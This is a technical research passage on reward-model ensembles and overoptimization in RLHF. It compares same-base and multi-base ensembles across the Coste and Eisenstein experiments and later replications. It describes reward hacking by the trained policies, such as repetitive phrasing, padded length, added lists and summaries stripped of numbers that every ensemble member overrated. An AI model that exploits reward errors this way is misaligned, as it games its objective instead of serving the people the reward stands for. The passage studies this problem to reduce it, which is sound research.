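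Together, these results suggest that Gleave and Irving's negative finding on active learning does not hold for same-base ensembles in general. They are weaker evidence that such ensembles are safe to optimize against. For active learning, disagreement only has to pick out some comparisons worth labelling. Comparisons that all the members get wrong in the same way are among the last to receive a human label. In AERO, the ensemble would label many of these itself, and the policy would then learn from the mistakes.

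## The 2023 test in which same-base ensembles nearly ended overoptimization

Combining reward models that share a base can still correct many of their individual mistakes. The strongest evidence comes from a 2023 paper by Coste and colleagues, later presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. They optimized policies against five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. Two of their three rules for combining scores prevented overoptimization altogether in best-of-n selection, and needed only a small KL penalty to do the same in reinforcement learning.

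### A reward model in place of human judges

The 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people to label the preference data and score the optimized policy. The labels contained no noise because the answer with the higher score was always marked as preferred.

Coste and colleagues kept this design but used openly available models. Their reference evaluator was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. It is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on human preferences (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*). The ensemble members came from Pythia, a different family of open models, and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

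Coste and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy and the reward models' base on 10,000 example answers to teach them to follow instructions. The policy then wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the reference evaluator picked the better one. In a second version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained all five members of an ensemble for five passes over identical data, including the same flipped labels. For comparison, they also optimized against each member alone and averaged the five results.

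### Best-of-n selection

For each of 1,000 prompts, the policy wrote 12,500 answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of all 12,500 corresponds to a divergence of about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final score from the reference evaluator by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization, while taking the plain mean led to it only with noisy labels.

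The choice of rule mattered less than this contrast suggests. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the evaluator preferred the mean's answers to a single model's 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Most of the benefit therefore came from using five models instead of one. The benefit was larger for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, where the mean won 72% of comparisons and the variance penalty won 74%.

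A rough calculation indicates how independent the errors must have been. Suppose that quality and errors are independent and normal, and that the reported percentages measure gains over the starting policy. The gain from best-of-n selection is then proportional to

Var(quality)/√(Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Averaging five members multiplies the error variance by k = 0.2 + 0.8ρ, so it can raise the gain by a factor of at most 1/√k. A 30% improvement requires ρ below 0.49, and a 75% improvement requires ρ below 0.16. The true correlation may have been higher, because the single models' quality peaked and then fell, which this calculation does not allow for. Still, improvements this large would be hard to get if the members made mostly the same mistakes.

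With clean labels, the individual members had similar validation losses, but only some of them led to overoptimization when optimized against. The member with the highest loss was among those that did not. This underspecification comes from the fine-tuning seed alone. It favours ensembles because taking the minimum score across members gives no reward for a hack that even one member scores correctly.

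The test with clean labels was easy, however. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe without label noise, even with single reward models, because they could not use a larger n. The experiment also ended at 8.4 nats. The ensembles' quality had not clearly peaked before that point, but it could have fallen with further optimization.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning took the policy further. Yang and colleagues, who used the same reference evaluator, give an example of overoptimization against a single reward model. Asked to name a company that gives back to its community, the policy repeated phrases about ensuring quality and integrity until the answer ended. The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the reference evaluator scored it −0.9.

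Coste and colleagues trained their policies for 3,000 steps of PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization but did not end it. The overoptimization that remained is evidence of shared error. The minimum of five scores is high only when all five are high, so the policy must have found answers that every member overrated. We can't tell from the experiment whether these errors came from the members' shared base or from their common preference data.

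With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing quality. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed β = 0.2, and a penalty that strong held back much of the improvement. The ensembles remained stable when training continued to 10,000 steps, and they still helped when 35% of the labels were wrong.

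Longer training under a fixed penalty is a weaker test than it may seem, because the policy approaches a fixed optimum instead of moving ever further from where it started. With β = 0.01, a shared error of only 0.05 points would multiply an answer's odds at that optimum by about 150. PPO probably stopped well short of the optimum.

Disagreement among the members was also more useful here than in Gleave and Irving's experiment. When the policy was trained against the mean score of models trained on clean labels, the variance of the members' scores almost tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5, compared with only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was thus moving towards answers that some members overrated and others did not. Disagreement can identify many of the overrated answers that optimization finds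 even if it is a weak guide to error on ordinary answers, which is what Gleave and Irving tested.

### Flipped labels and biased labels

Random flips have no pattern to learn, so they need not cause shared errors even though all five members trained on the same flipped labels. If the better answer wins 75% of the time, the loss is smallest when σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) = 0.75, which puts the better answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The flips shrink the gap between good and bad answers but do not reverse it. They do harm when a network fits particular wrong labels, and how it fits them probably depends heavily on the seed. The higher initial disagreement among members trained on noisy labels supports this explanation.

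Human mistakes are less random. Suppose that annotators like long answers. They always choose the better answer when it is the longer one, as it is in half of the pairs, but only half the time when it is shorter. Again 25% of the labels are wrong, but a reward model now fits the data best by scoring the two answers equally whenever the better one is shorter. Every ensemble member learns to reward length, whatever its seed, so averaging does not remove the error.

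The design excludes errors of this kind because the model that defines true quality also produces the labels. If the reference evaluator gives long answers higher scores, then long answers are better by definition. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their experiments, which could not capture any gap between the labels and what people really want. This is one likely reason Eisenstein and colleagues got a less favourable result with human preference data.

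Uniform flipping also differs from ordinary disagreement, which is presumably most common when two answers are almost equally good. Aouad and colleagues, who used the synthetic design without ensembles in 2026, drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of flipping them uniformly. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and near ties were the most likely to change. Coste and colleagues flipped clear-cut pairs just as often as near ties, which added many large, random errors, the kind ensembles remove best.

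### Errors inherited from the base

The five members shared a Pythia base, so the absence of human bias does not fully explain the result. If that base had led all of them to overrate some kind of answer, and the LLaMA evaluator had not overrated it too, quality would have fallen under every rule. This hardly happened in best-of-n selection. Either the inherited errors were small compared with the individual ones, or 46,000 comparisons were enough to correct them. The second possibility is plausible because the policy that wrote the training answers was also the starting point for optimization, so the reward models had been trained on many answers like those they later scored.

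Inherited errors that the evaluator shares would not show up. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to real settings because of "substantial correlation between RMs". All of their reward models, including the reference evaluator, came from the GPT-3 family. Using LLaMA to evaluate Pythia should reduce this problem, but both families learned from large amounts of web text and may have picked up some of the same errors.

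The paper's sample answers contain the kind of factual errors an evaluator can miss. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on the minimum names the right airport but places it about 43 miles away, and the policy trained with the variance penalty places it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. A small policy may not have learned the distance, but such mistakes lower the measured quality only if the evaluator detects them.

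Coste and colleagues did not compare their ensembles with a multi-base ensemble or report the correlation between members' errors. Their experiment therefore shows that a same-base ensemble can be enough when most exploitable errors are specific to individual members, but not how often this is the case.

### Later experiments with the same design

Coste and colleagues asked others to repeat their work with different data and larger models. Yang and colleagues, including Coste, confirmed the benefit of ensembles in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples. They trained the ensemble members with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns small additions to them. The ensemble clearly outperformed a single model even though its members stayed this close to their base.

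Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, ran the experiment on Meta's OPT models and used the lowest score from three ensemble members. The ensemble again reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning. Three scoring layers on a single shared network did about as well as three separate models, with one pass over the preference data instead of three. The reference evaluator was a larger OPT model, so the test would not have detected errors common to that family.

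Two papers from 2025 are less encouraging, though both used ensembles as baselines for their own methods and so had less reason to tune them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a Llama 3 evaluator and smaller TinyLlama reward models. Using the ensemble's minimum score still led to overoptimization. They also found that a reward model agreed with the evaluator on 76% of comparisons when the policy's answer resembled text in the training data, but on only 58% when it did not. They suggest that all members of an ensemble may make the same errors on unfamiliar answers.

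Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, stayed closest to the original experiment, using the same reference evaluator and 44-million-parameter Pythia reward models. In reinforcement learning, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing variance led to overoptimization early. Averaging the rewards worked better, but every method failed eventually. Their ensembles had three members instead of five, which may explain part of the difference from the original results, since Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between three members and four.

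Lochab and Zhang also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs whose correct ranking does not depend on the AlpacaFarm evaluator:

| RewardBench category | Single model | Mean of three | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81% | 83% | 94% |
| Reasoning | 67% | 64% | 78% |
| Safety | 41% | 41% | 35% |
| Hard chat | 31% | 32% | 20% |

The last column applies the accuracy formula Φ(√m_eff · μ/s) with three independent members, each as accurate as the single model. Where a model is right less than half the time, averaging independent errors would lower accuracy, because the average more reliably reflects the model's typical preference, which is for the wrong answer. In every category, the ensemble's accuracy was much closer to the single model's than to the prediction for independent errors. The 1.3-billion-parameter models gave similar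 results, with an average accuracy of 58.2% both for one model and for the mean of three. The shared errors could come from the base, the evaluator's labels or the small size of the models. These reward models were very similar to those whose errors had offset one another under the AlpacaFarm evaluator, but they made largely the same mistakes when judged by a different standard.

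## Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

Testing whether a shared base causes reward models to make similar errors requires several pretrained bases that differ only by chance, and such bases are rare. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google made fifteen of them for *Helping or Herding?* (2023, revised 2024). This let them compare reward models from the same base with reward models from different bases, which Gleave and Irving had not done. Multi-base ensembles generally did better than same-base ensembles, and both did better than single reward models, but neither kind of ensemble eliminated overoptimization.

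### Five bases at each of three sizes

The bases were versions of T5, a Google language model that learns to restore missing stretches of text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained it from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, at three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they made five runs with different seeds. No run covered the whole collection, so the five bases learned from different text from the same source.

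They then fine-tuned each base five times with different fine-tuning seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every combination of size and task. There were three tasks:

- TL;DR, the summaries of Reddit posts that Gleave and Irving had also used, with human comparisons as training data.
- HELPFULNESS, in which people compared two replies from a digital assistant. Half of the data went to the reward models and half to the policy.
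- XSum/NLI, in which a summary of a news article should contain only what the article supports. Here the reward models learned from single labelled examples and not from comparisons.

The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for the summaries and a small version of PaLM 2 for the dialogues. Best-of-n selection went up to n = 64 on TL;DR and n = 32 on HELPFULNESS, which correspond to KL divergences of at most 3.2 and 2.5 nats. For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalties.

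Two reference evaluators scored the results. One was T5-XXL, a larger T5 model that the team fine-tuned on the same preference data as the reward models. It agreed with the human labels on 79.5% of TL;DR comparisons and 71.5% of HELPFULNESS comparisons, more than any of the smaller models. Because it was trained on the same labels, it could share some of the reward models' errors, so the team also prompted the largest PaLM 2 model to choose between an optimized answer and one from the starting policy. They sampled eight choices for each order of the two answers and took the majority. PaLM 2 had not been trained on the preference data, but it was expensive to run, so they used it only with the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

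### Equal on validation data, different after selection

The 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on validation data, so validation accuracy gave little reason to choose one over another. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on HELPFULNESS (standard deviation 0.6).

The differences appeared when one reward model selected the best of n answers and the others scored its choice. For 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, the average score at n = 1, where there is no selection, was 0.673 whichever model gave it. At n = 64, the selecting model scored its own choice 2.881 on average, other reward models from the same base scored it 2.631, and models from different bases scored it 2.349. The selecting model thus overstated its choice by 0.532 points relative to different-base models. Same-base models scored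 the choice 0.250 points lower than the selecting model did, which revealed 47% of the overstatement, and they shared the rest.

The next table repeats this calculation for every size, using the scores in the paper's appendix at the largest n for each task.

| Task and size of reward model | Selecting model | Same base | Different base | Share of overstatement that a same-base model detects (calculated) |
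|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 | 27% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 2.907 | 2.744 | 2.348 | 29% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 47% |
| HELPFULNESS, 220 million | 2.267 | 2.139 | 1.910 | 36% |
| HELPFULNESS, 770 million | 2.291 | 2.134 | 1.962 | 48% |
| HELPFULNESS, 3 billion | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 | 59% |

The true overstatement is probably larger than any of these figures imply. All 25 reward models learned from the same preference labels, so a reward model with a different base will miss most errors that come from the labels.

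This affects a common check for overoptimization, which is to train a second reward model and see whether its score rises along with the first one's. The researchers who collected the HELPFULNESS data did this in 2022 with two reward models trained on separate halves of their preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the bases of both models came from the same pretraining data, so the gap between the scores may have understated overoptimization. By their figures, a second reward model from the same base would miss between 41% and 73% of the overstatement that a model from a different pretraining run detects.

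Reward models from the same base also selected the same answer more often than models from different bases. On TL;DR, with 3-billion-parameter models and n = 64 candidates, two models from the same base agreed on the best answer 43.3% of the time, and two from different bases agreed 26.2% of the time. Chance agreement would be 1.6%. On HELPFULNESS with n = 32, the figures were 46.6% and 34.5%. Two models from different bases usually disagreed about the best answer even with only 16 candidates, at every model size and on both tasks.

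Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on TL;DR, the team sampled five answers to each validation prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most under a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for pairs from different pretrained bases. Training was therefore producing answers that the reward models ranked differently, which are the answers where an ensemble can help.

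### A minimum for the error correlation

The scores also give a rough estimate of how much each seed matters. This estimate assumes that two reward models' scores for answers to the same prompt are jointly normal, with equal variances and correlation r. If one model selects an answer that it scores g points above average, the other will on average score that answer r·g points above average. At n = 64 on TL;DR, the 3-billion-parameter models scored the answers they selected 2.208 points above the starting average. Models with the same base scored those answers 1.958 points above it, and models with different bases scored them 1.676 points above it, so r is about 0.89 for a shared base and 0.76 for different bases.

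On this estimate, 11% of the variance in scores depends on the fine-tuning seed, 13% depends on the pretraining seed, and 76% is common to all 25 models. The share of overstatement that a same-base model detects is then the fine-tuning part divided by the sum of the fine-tuning and pretraining parts. This share should not depend on n, and it barely does. For the 220-million-parameter models on TL;DR, it is 27% at every n from 2 to 64.

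The common 76% includes true quality and every error that comes from the preference data, the T5 architecture or the web text. The scores are not enough to separate quality from these errors. But if errors are independent of quality, the scores set a minimum for ρ, the correlation between the errors of same-base models. ρ would be lowest if the common part were all quality, because the errors would then consist only of the two seed-dependent parts. In that case, ρ would equal the pretraining part's share of their sum.

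For TL;DR, this minimum correlation is 0.53 at 3 billion parameters and 0.73 at 220 million. By the formula for the effective number of members, any same-base ensemble would then be worth at most 1.9 independent members for the larger models and 1.4 for the smaller ones. For HELPFULNESS, the minimum ranges from 0.41 to 0.64. Any error shared by all 25 models would make the true correlation higher.

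### Ensembles in best-of-n selection

Each ensemble had five members, and each multi-base ensemble had one from each base. The next table covers ensembles that averaged their members' scores. It gives the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for HELPFULNESS.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Same-base ensemble | Multi-base ensemble |
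|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| HELPFULNESS, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| HELPFULNESS, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| HELPFULNESS, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

With the largest models on TL;DR, combining five fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate by 2.0 percentage points over a single model, and using five pretrained bases added another 2.7. On HELPFULNESS, most of the improvement came from combining models (2.6 points), and using separate bases added another 1.1.

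On TL;DR, separate bases also mattered more than the rule for combining scores. At 770 million and 3 billion parameters, a multi-base ensemble using its weakest rule, the minimum, beat a same-base ensemble using its best rule. This did not hold on HELPFULNESS, where at 3 billion parameters the same-base mean won 80.5% of comparisons and the multi-base median won 79.8%. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest reward models on TL;DR.

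The results agree well with the estimate from the cross-scoring experiment. Averaging five members removes four fifths of the variance they don't share. A same-base ensemble removes this fraction of the fine-tuning part alone, while a multi-base ensemble also removes it from the pretraining part. If both reductions are small, the fraction of the multi-base ensemble's improvement that a same-base ensemble achieves should be about the same as the fraction of overstatement that a same-base model detects. On TL;DR, same-base ensembles achieved 21%, 23% and 45% of the improvement in T5-XXL's average score, in order of size, where the detected shares were 27%, 29% and 47%. On HELPFULNESS, they achieved 38%, 41% and 60%, against 36%, 48% and 59%. Same-base ensembles look better when measured by win rate, which ignores how much better an answer is. They achieved 38 to 43% of the improvement on TL;DR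 and 52 to 70% on HELPFULNESS.

The parameters of an ensemble could instead go into a single larger reward model. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.85 billion parameters in total. A multi-base ensemble of five such models won 85.0% of comparisons on TL;DR, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model at 85.3%, and did slightly better than the single model on HELPFULNESS. A same-base ensemble of the same size did worse than the single model on both tasks, though only by 0.3 points on HELPFULNESS.

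Evaluations by PaLM 2 partly confirmed the ranking. In these evaluations, single models were significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Multi-base ensembles were significantly better than same-base ensembles on TL;DR, but the two did not differ significantly on HELPFULNESS.

### Collapse under a weak KL penalty

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n did, and quality fell in many of its runs. The next table shows T5-XXL's average score for HELPFULNESS policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles again averaged their members' scores.

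| KL penalty β | Single model | Same-base ensemble | Multi-base ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Under a strong penalty (β = 0.3), the policies hardly changed, and the choice of reward made little difference. At β = 0.025, the single models and the same-base ensemble produced far worse policies than at β = 0.3. Quality also declined with the multi-base ensemble, but the decline began at a weaker penalty and was smaller.

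On TL;DR, reward models of this size gave poor results with a weak penalty. At β = 0.01, the average score was −1.78 with a single model, −1.31 with a same-base ensemble and −0.82 with a multi-base ensemble, compared with about −0.96 for all three under the strongest penalty, β = 0.5. A same-base ensemble that used the median did worse than a single model.

The two kinds of ensemble differed most clearly with the 770-million-parameter models on TL;DR. When the penalty dropped from 0.03 to 0.01, the score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with single models and from 1.66 to 1.56 with the same-base ensemble, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the multi-base ensemble. In this case, sharing a base was enough to cause overoptimization instead of further improvement.

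With the largest reward models, separate bases helped less. At β = 0.01 on TL;DR, ensembles that averaged their members' scores reached 2.36 with a shared base and 2.37 with separate bases, both far above the 1.73 of single models. Taking the median instead gave 2.21 and 2.43. On HELPFULNESS, averaging gave 2.56 and 2.65. Policies trained with the same penalty, as in these comparisons, can diverge from the starting policy by different amounts. After allowing for divergence, Eisenstein and colleagues found multi-base ensembles consistently better.

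On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble brought small improvements and performed similarly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is because every reward model for factuality led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### What a second evaluator revealed

By T5-XXL's scores, multi-base ensembles led to overoptimization only with the smallest reward models. PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, even though PaLM 2 judged only policies trained against the largest reward models, which had done best by T5-XXL's scores.

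T5-XXL most likely learned some of the reward models' errors from the preference data they shared. But PaLM 2 also differed from the reward models in architecture and pretraining, so the experiment does not show how much of the discrepancy comes from the labels and how much from what all T5 models have in common. PaLM 2 may also have missed some errors, especially on HELPFULNESS, where the policy was from the PaLM 2 family.

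The same problem affects any experiment whose evaluator is trained on the same data as the reward models. The ranking of single models, same-base ensembles and multi-base ensembles is probably reliable, because the evaluator's errors affect all three. The conclusion that a given ensemble has stopped overoptimization is much less reliable.

### Why Coste and colleagues had better results

Coste and colleagues found that same-base ensembles almost eliminated overoptimization and greatly improved the results of best-of-n selection. The T5 same-base ensembles added about two percentage points to a win rate. Ensembles beat a single reward model in both experiments, but the size of the improvement differed for at least three reasons.

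One difference is that the labels in the earlier experiment came from the model that evaluated the final policy, so they contained no human biases, while the T5 reward models were trained on labels from people. Eisenstein and colleagues consider real human data an important reason for their more negative conclusions.

But this can't explain the small gains measured with T5-XXL, because T5-XXL would also have reflected the annotators' preferences. A second reason is that the members of the T5 ensembles had less individual error to cancel. The largest gains in the earlier experiment implied error correlations below about 0.49 with clean labels and 0.16 with noisy ones, whereas the correlation between same-base T5 models on TL;DR was at least 0.53 under similar assumptions. Training may explain much of this difference. Coste and colleagues made five passes over the data, including any flipped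 labels. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which tends to come before a network fits much noise.

A replication with very small reward models supports the idea that noise makes same-base ensembles look good. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) passed each answer through a Gemma model once, stored the resulting vector, and trained small networks and decision-tree models on the stored vectors, so all members of an ensemble shared the same base representation of each answer. The study trained 12,000 models in under a day without a graphics processor, and varied the share of wrong labels from about 45% down to 5%. Averaging ten models significantly improved performance, but the benefit shrank when the labels were nearly clean. As in the original experiment, a reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

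The third reason is how hard the policy was optimized. Coste and colleagues tracked the score and the divergence during a single training run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its divergence, so a reward model's worst errors may remain undiscovered. They instead trained each policy roughly to convergence. Their objection applies only to reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, Coste and colleagues went to n = 12,500, compared with 64 in the T5 experiments, and the T5 results do not contradict their finding that quality held up there.

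Coste and colleagues' penalty of 0.01 is not comparable with a penalty of 0.01 in the T5 experiments, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Without any penalty, they also saw some overoptimization with every ensemble. The papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Same-base ensembles work well against errors that differ from one fine-tuning run to the next, and Coste and colleagues' experiment had an unusually high proportion of these errors.

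### One old model family, and only the seed

The experiment cleanly isolates the effect of separate pretraining runs, but it varied only the seed. All the bases had the same architecture and drew on the same web text, so the results show roughly the least diversity that separate pretraining can bring. The results also can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the text sample, because the seed set both. There were only five runs at each size, and the appendix tables give averages over them without a measure of spread, so one unusual base could have influenced the comparison.

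T5 is an old model, and 3 billion parameters is small for a reward model in 2026. It is hard to predict how the results would change with size. As the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, the share of overstatement that a same-base model detects rose from 27% to 47% on TL;DR and from 36% to 59% on HELPFULNESS. If this trend continued, most of the available diversity in large models would come from fine-tuning seeds, but three sizes are too few to rely on. The overstatement itself was about the same at 3 billion parameters as at 220 million on HELPFULNESS, and it almost doubled on TL;DR.

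No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Theoretical papers from 2026 by Afrin and Shihab and by Monteiro Paes and colleagues still cite the T5 experiment as the evidence that shared errors remain in an ensemble.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the closest recent study, though it is not about reward models. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each network on a new task, calculating angles between pairs of cities. The fine-tuning examples used cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

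The networks' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. On questions like those in fine-tuning, median accuracy was 89%, and networks that failed on the mixed questions did as well as those that succeeded. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks fourteen times each. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except in networks near the threshold between failure and success.

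As with the T5 reward models, performance was equal on familiar data but differed widely on unfamiliar data, mainly because of pretraining. Yang and Park also combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. Neither the weights nor the data order alone predicted how well the combination would do, so a good base seems to depend on both together. Their artificial task has little to do with human preferences, so the numbers are unlikely to hold for reward models.

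Two studies from 2026 used newer language models as evaluators, but neither varied the pretraining seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between reward models based on Llama and those based on Gemma, even with identical preference data and training settings. This confirms that the base still matters in newer models, though the two families differ in far more than their pretraining seed.

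Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability with which four language models from different families answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but late in training it fell while the reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator. The four evaluators were prompted models, not reward models trained on preferences, and one of them was the policy itself. Still, the outcome resembles what happened with the multi-base T5 ensembles under a weak penalty. In a separate test with a single evaluator, giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems prevented most of the decline.

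The pretrained models needed for a proper repetition already exist. Eisenstein and colleagues released all fifteen T5 bases. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Coste and colleagues built their smallest reward models from the 14-million-parameter Pythia, so their experiment could now include a multi-base ensemble. Running it with both artificial and human labels would show how much of the difference between the two papers comes from the labels, but not what happens in reward models of the size developers now use.

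## Reward hacks that every member approved

Policies trained against an ensemble of T5 reward models with separate pretrained bases still picked up habits that raised every member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues found these habits by comparing the policies' answers after reinforcement learning with the starting policy's answers and with the preference data. They then measured five changes in policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models, where the reward was either one model's score or the mean score of five models with separate bases.

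### Lists, length, copying and missing numbers

| Task | Change under the multi-base ensemble | Same feature in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| HELPFULNESS (β = 0.05) | Share of answers containing a list rose to about 50% | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers |
| TL;DR (β = 0.01) | Summaries doubled in length | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| TL;DR (β = 0.01) | Longest stretch copied from the post doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
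| XSum/NLI (β = 0.03) | Summaries became shorter | No comparisons used |
| XSum/NLI (β = 0.03) | Summaries contained fewer numbers | No comparisons used |

Policies trained against single members changed in the same ways. In one HELPFULNESS example, every member gave an above-average score to a long reply that did not answer the question, an error that no rule for combining their scores can correct.

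The members agreed less about lists. The share of lists reached about 50% with three of the five members, and with the ensemble. Separate bases therefore seem to have made some difference, but not enough to change the mean. Using the minimum score might have discouraged lists if one member scored them poorly, but this analysis covered only the mean. A policy may also write few lists because it never tried them during training, regardless of how its reward model would have scored them.

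Not all of these changes are clearly harmful. A longer summary can contain more of what matters in the post, and T5-XXL scored the TL;DR policy that doubled its summaries' length higher than any other trained against reward models of this size. But T5-XXL was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have overrated long summaries too. The measurements show that the policies moved far from the answers annotators had compared, but not how much quality was lost, because no people judged the results.

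The factuality results have a simpler explanation. Those reward models learned to predict whether one text supports another. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so its high score may well be correct. The mistake was to reward factual support without also rewarding informativeness. An ensemble of perfect factuality models would have had the same flaw, which D'Amour and colleagues would call a structural failure.

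The same bases thus led to longer summaries with one kind of label and shorter summaries with another, so a general bias toward length inherited from T5 cannot explain both results.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(c/β) if a feature adds c points to its score. This makes it possible to estimate how large an advantage lists would have needed. Suppose that the starting policy wrote lists 8% of the time, like the preference data it learned from. Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5. With β = 0.05, this takes an advantage of only

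c = 0.05 · ln 11.5 = 0.12 points.

In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose list gives it a lead of 0.12 points wins 53% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. This preference would be almost invisible in the data. If 8% of answers contain a list, and the two answers in a pair are independent, about 15% of pairs have a list in only one answer. A 53% win rate in those pairs would put lists in about 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones.

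Eisenstein and colleagues found no preference for lists in the data, but their percentages can't rule out one this small. The reward models' preference for lists may have come from the labels or from somewhere else.

An even smaller preference can shift the average length. Suppose the lengths of the starting policy's summaries are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each extra unit of length raises the score by a. Multiplying the normal density by exp(a·length/β) moves its mean by a·s²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. With β = 0.01, if a summary one standard deviation longer scores 0.01 points higher, the average length rises by one standard deviation. An advantage of 0.01 points corresponds to winning 50.25% of comparisons.

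These figures describe the exact optimum, which PPO may not reach, and leave out every other feature of the answers. They do show why a weak preference in the data can have a strong effect on the policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the true quality lost by optimizing an imperfect reward depends on the exponential of the reward's error divided by the KL coefficient.

### Agreement far from the training data

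Amplification explains how a small advantage grows, but not why ensemble members still agree once answers are extreme. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model predicts that either answer could win, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move the policy into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

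A simple example is a set of straight lines fitted to a curve. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its true quality be 4x − x², which rises up to 200 words and then falls. All the training answers have between 50 and 150 words. In that range quality increases with length, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 2. Suppose noise in fitting gives five ensemble members slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

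| Length in words | True quality | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 300 | 3 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 | −5 | 10.1 | 11.7 |

Every line is within 0.3 points of true quality in the training range, but at least 15 points too high at 500 words. The members' scores spread apart as answers get longer, as the T5 reward models' rankings did during reinforcement learning. But this spread grows in proportion to the distance from the training data, while the shared error grows with the square of that distance. At 500 words, the minimum score is 10.1 and the mean minus the standard deviation is about 10.3, so both rules still rank the longest answer highest.

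The disagreement looks even smaller when the scores are converted to probabilities. On all five lines, the 500-word answer scores 7.2 to 8.8 points higher than the 100-word one, so its predicted probability of winning is always above 99.9%. Near a tie, however, a difference of 0.2 points between two members changes the predicted probability by about 5 percentage points.

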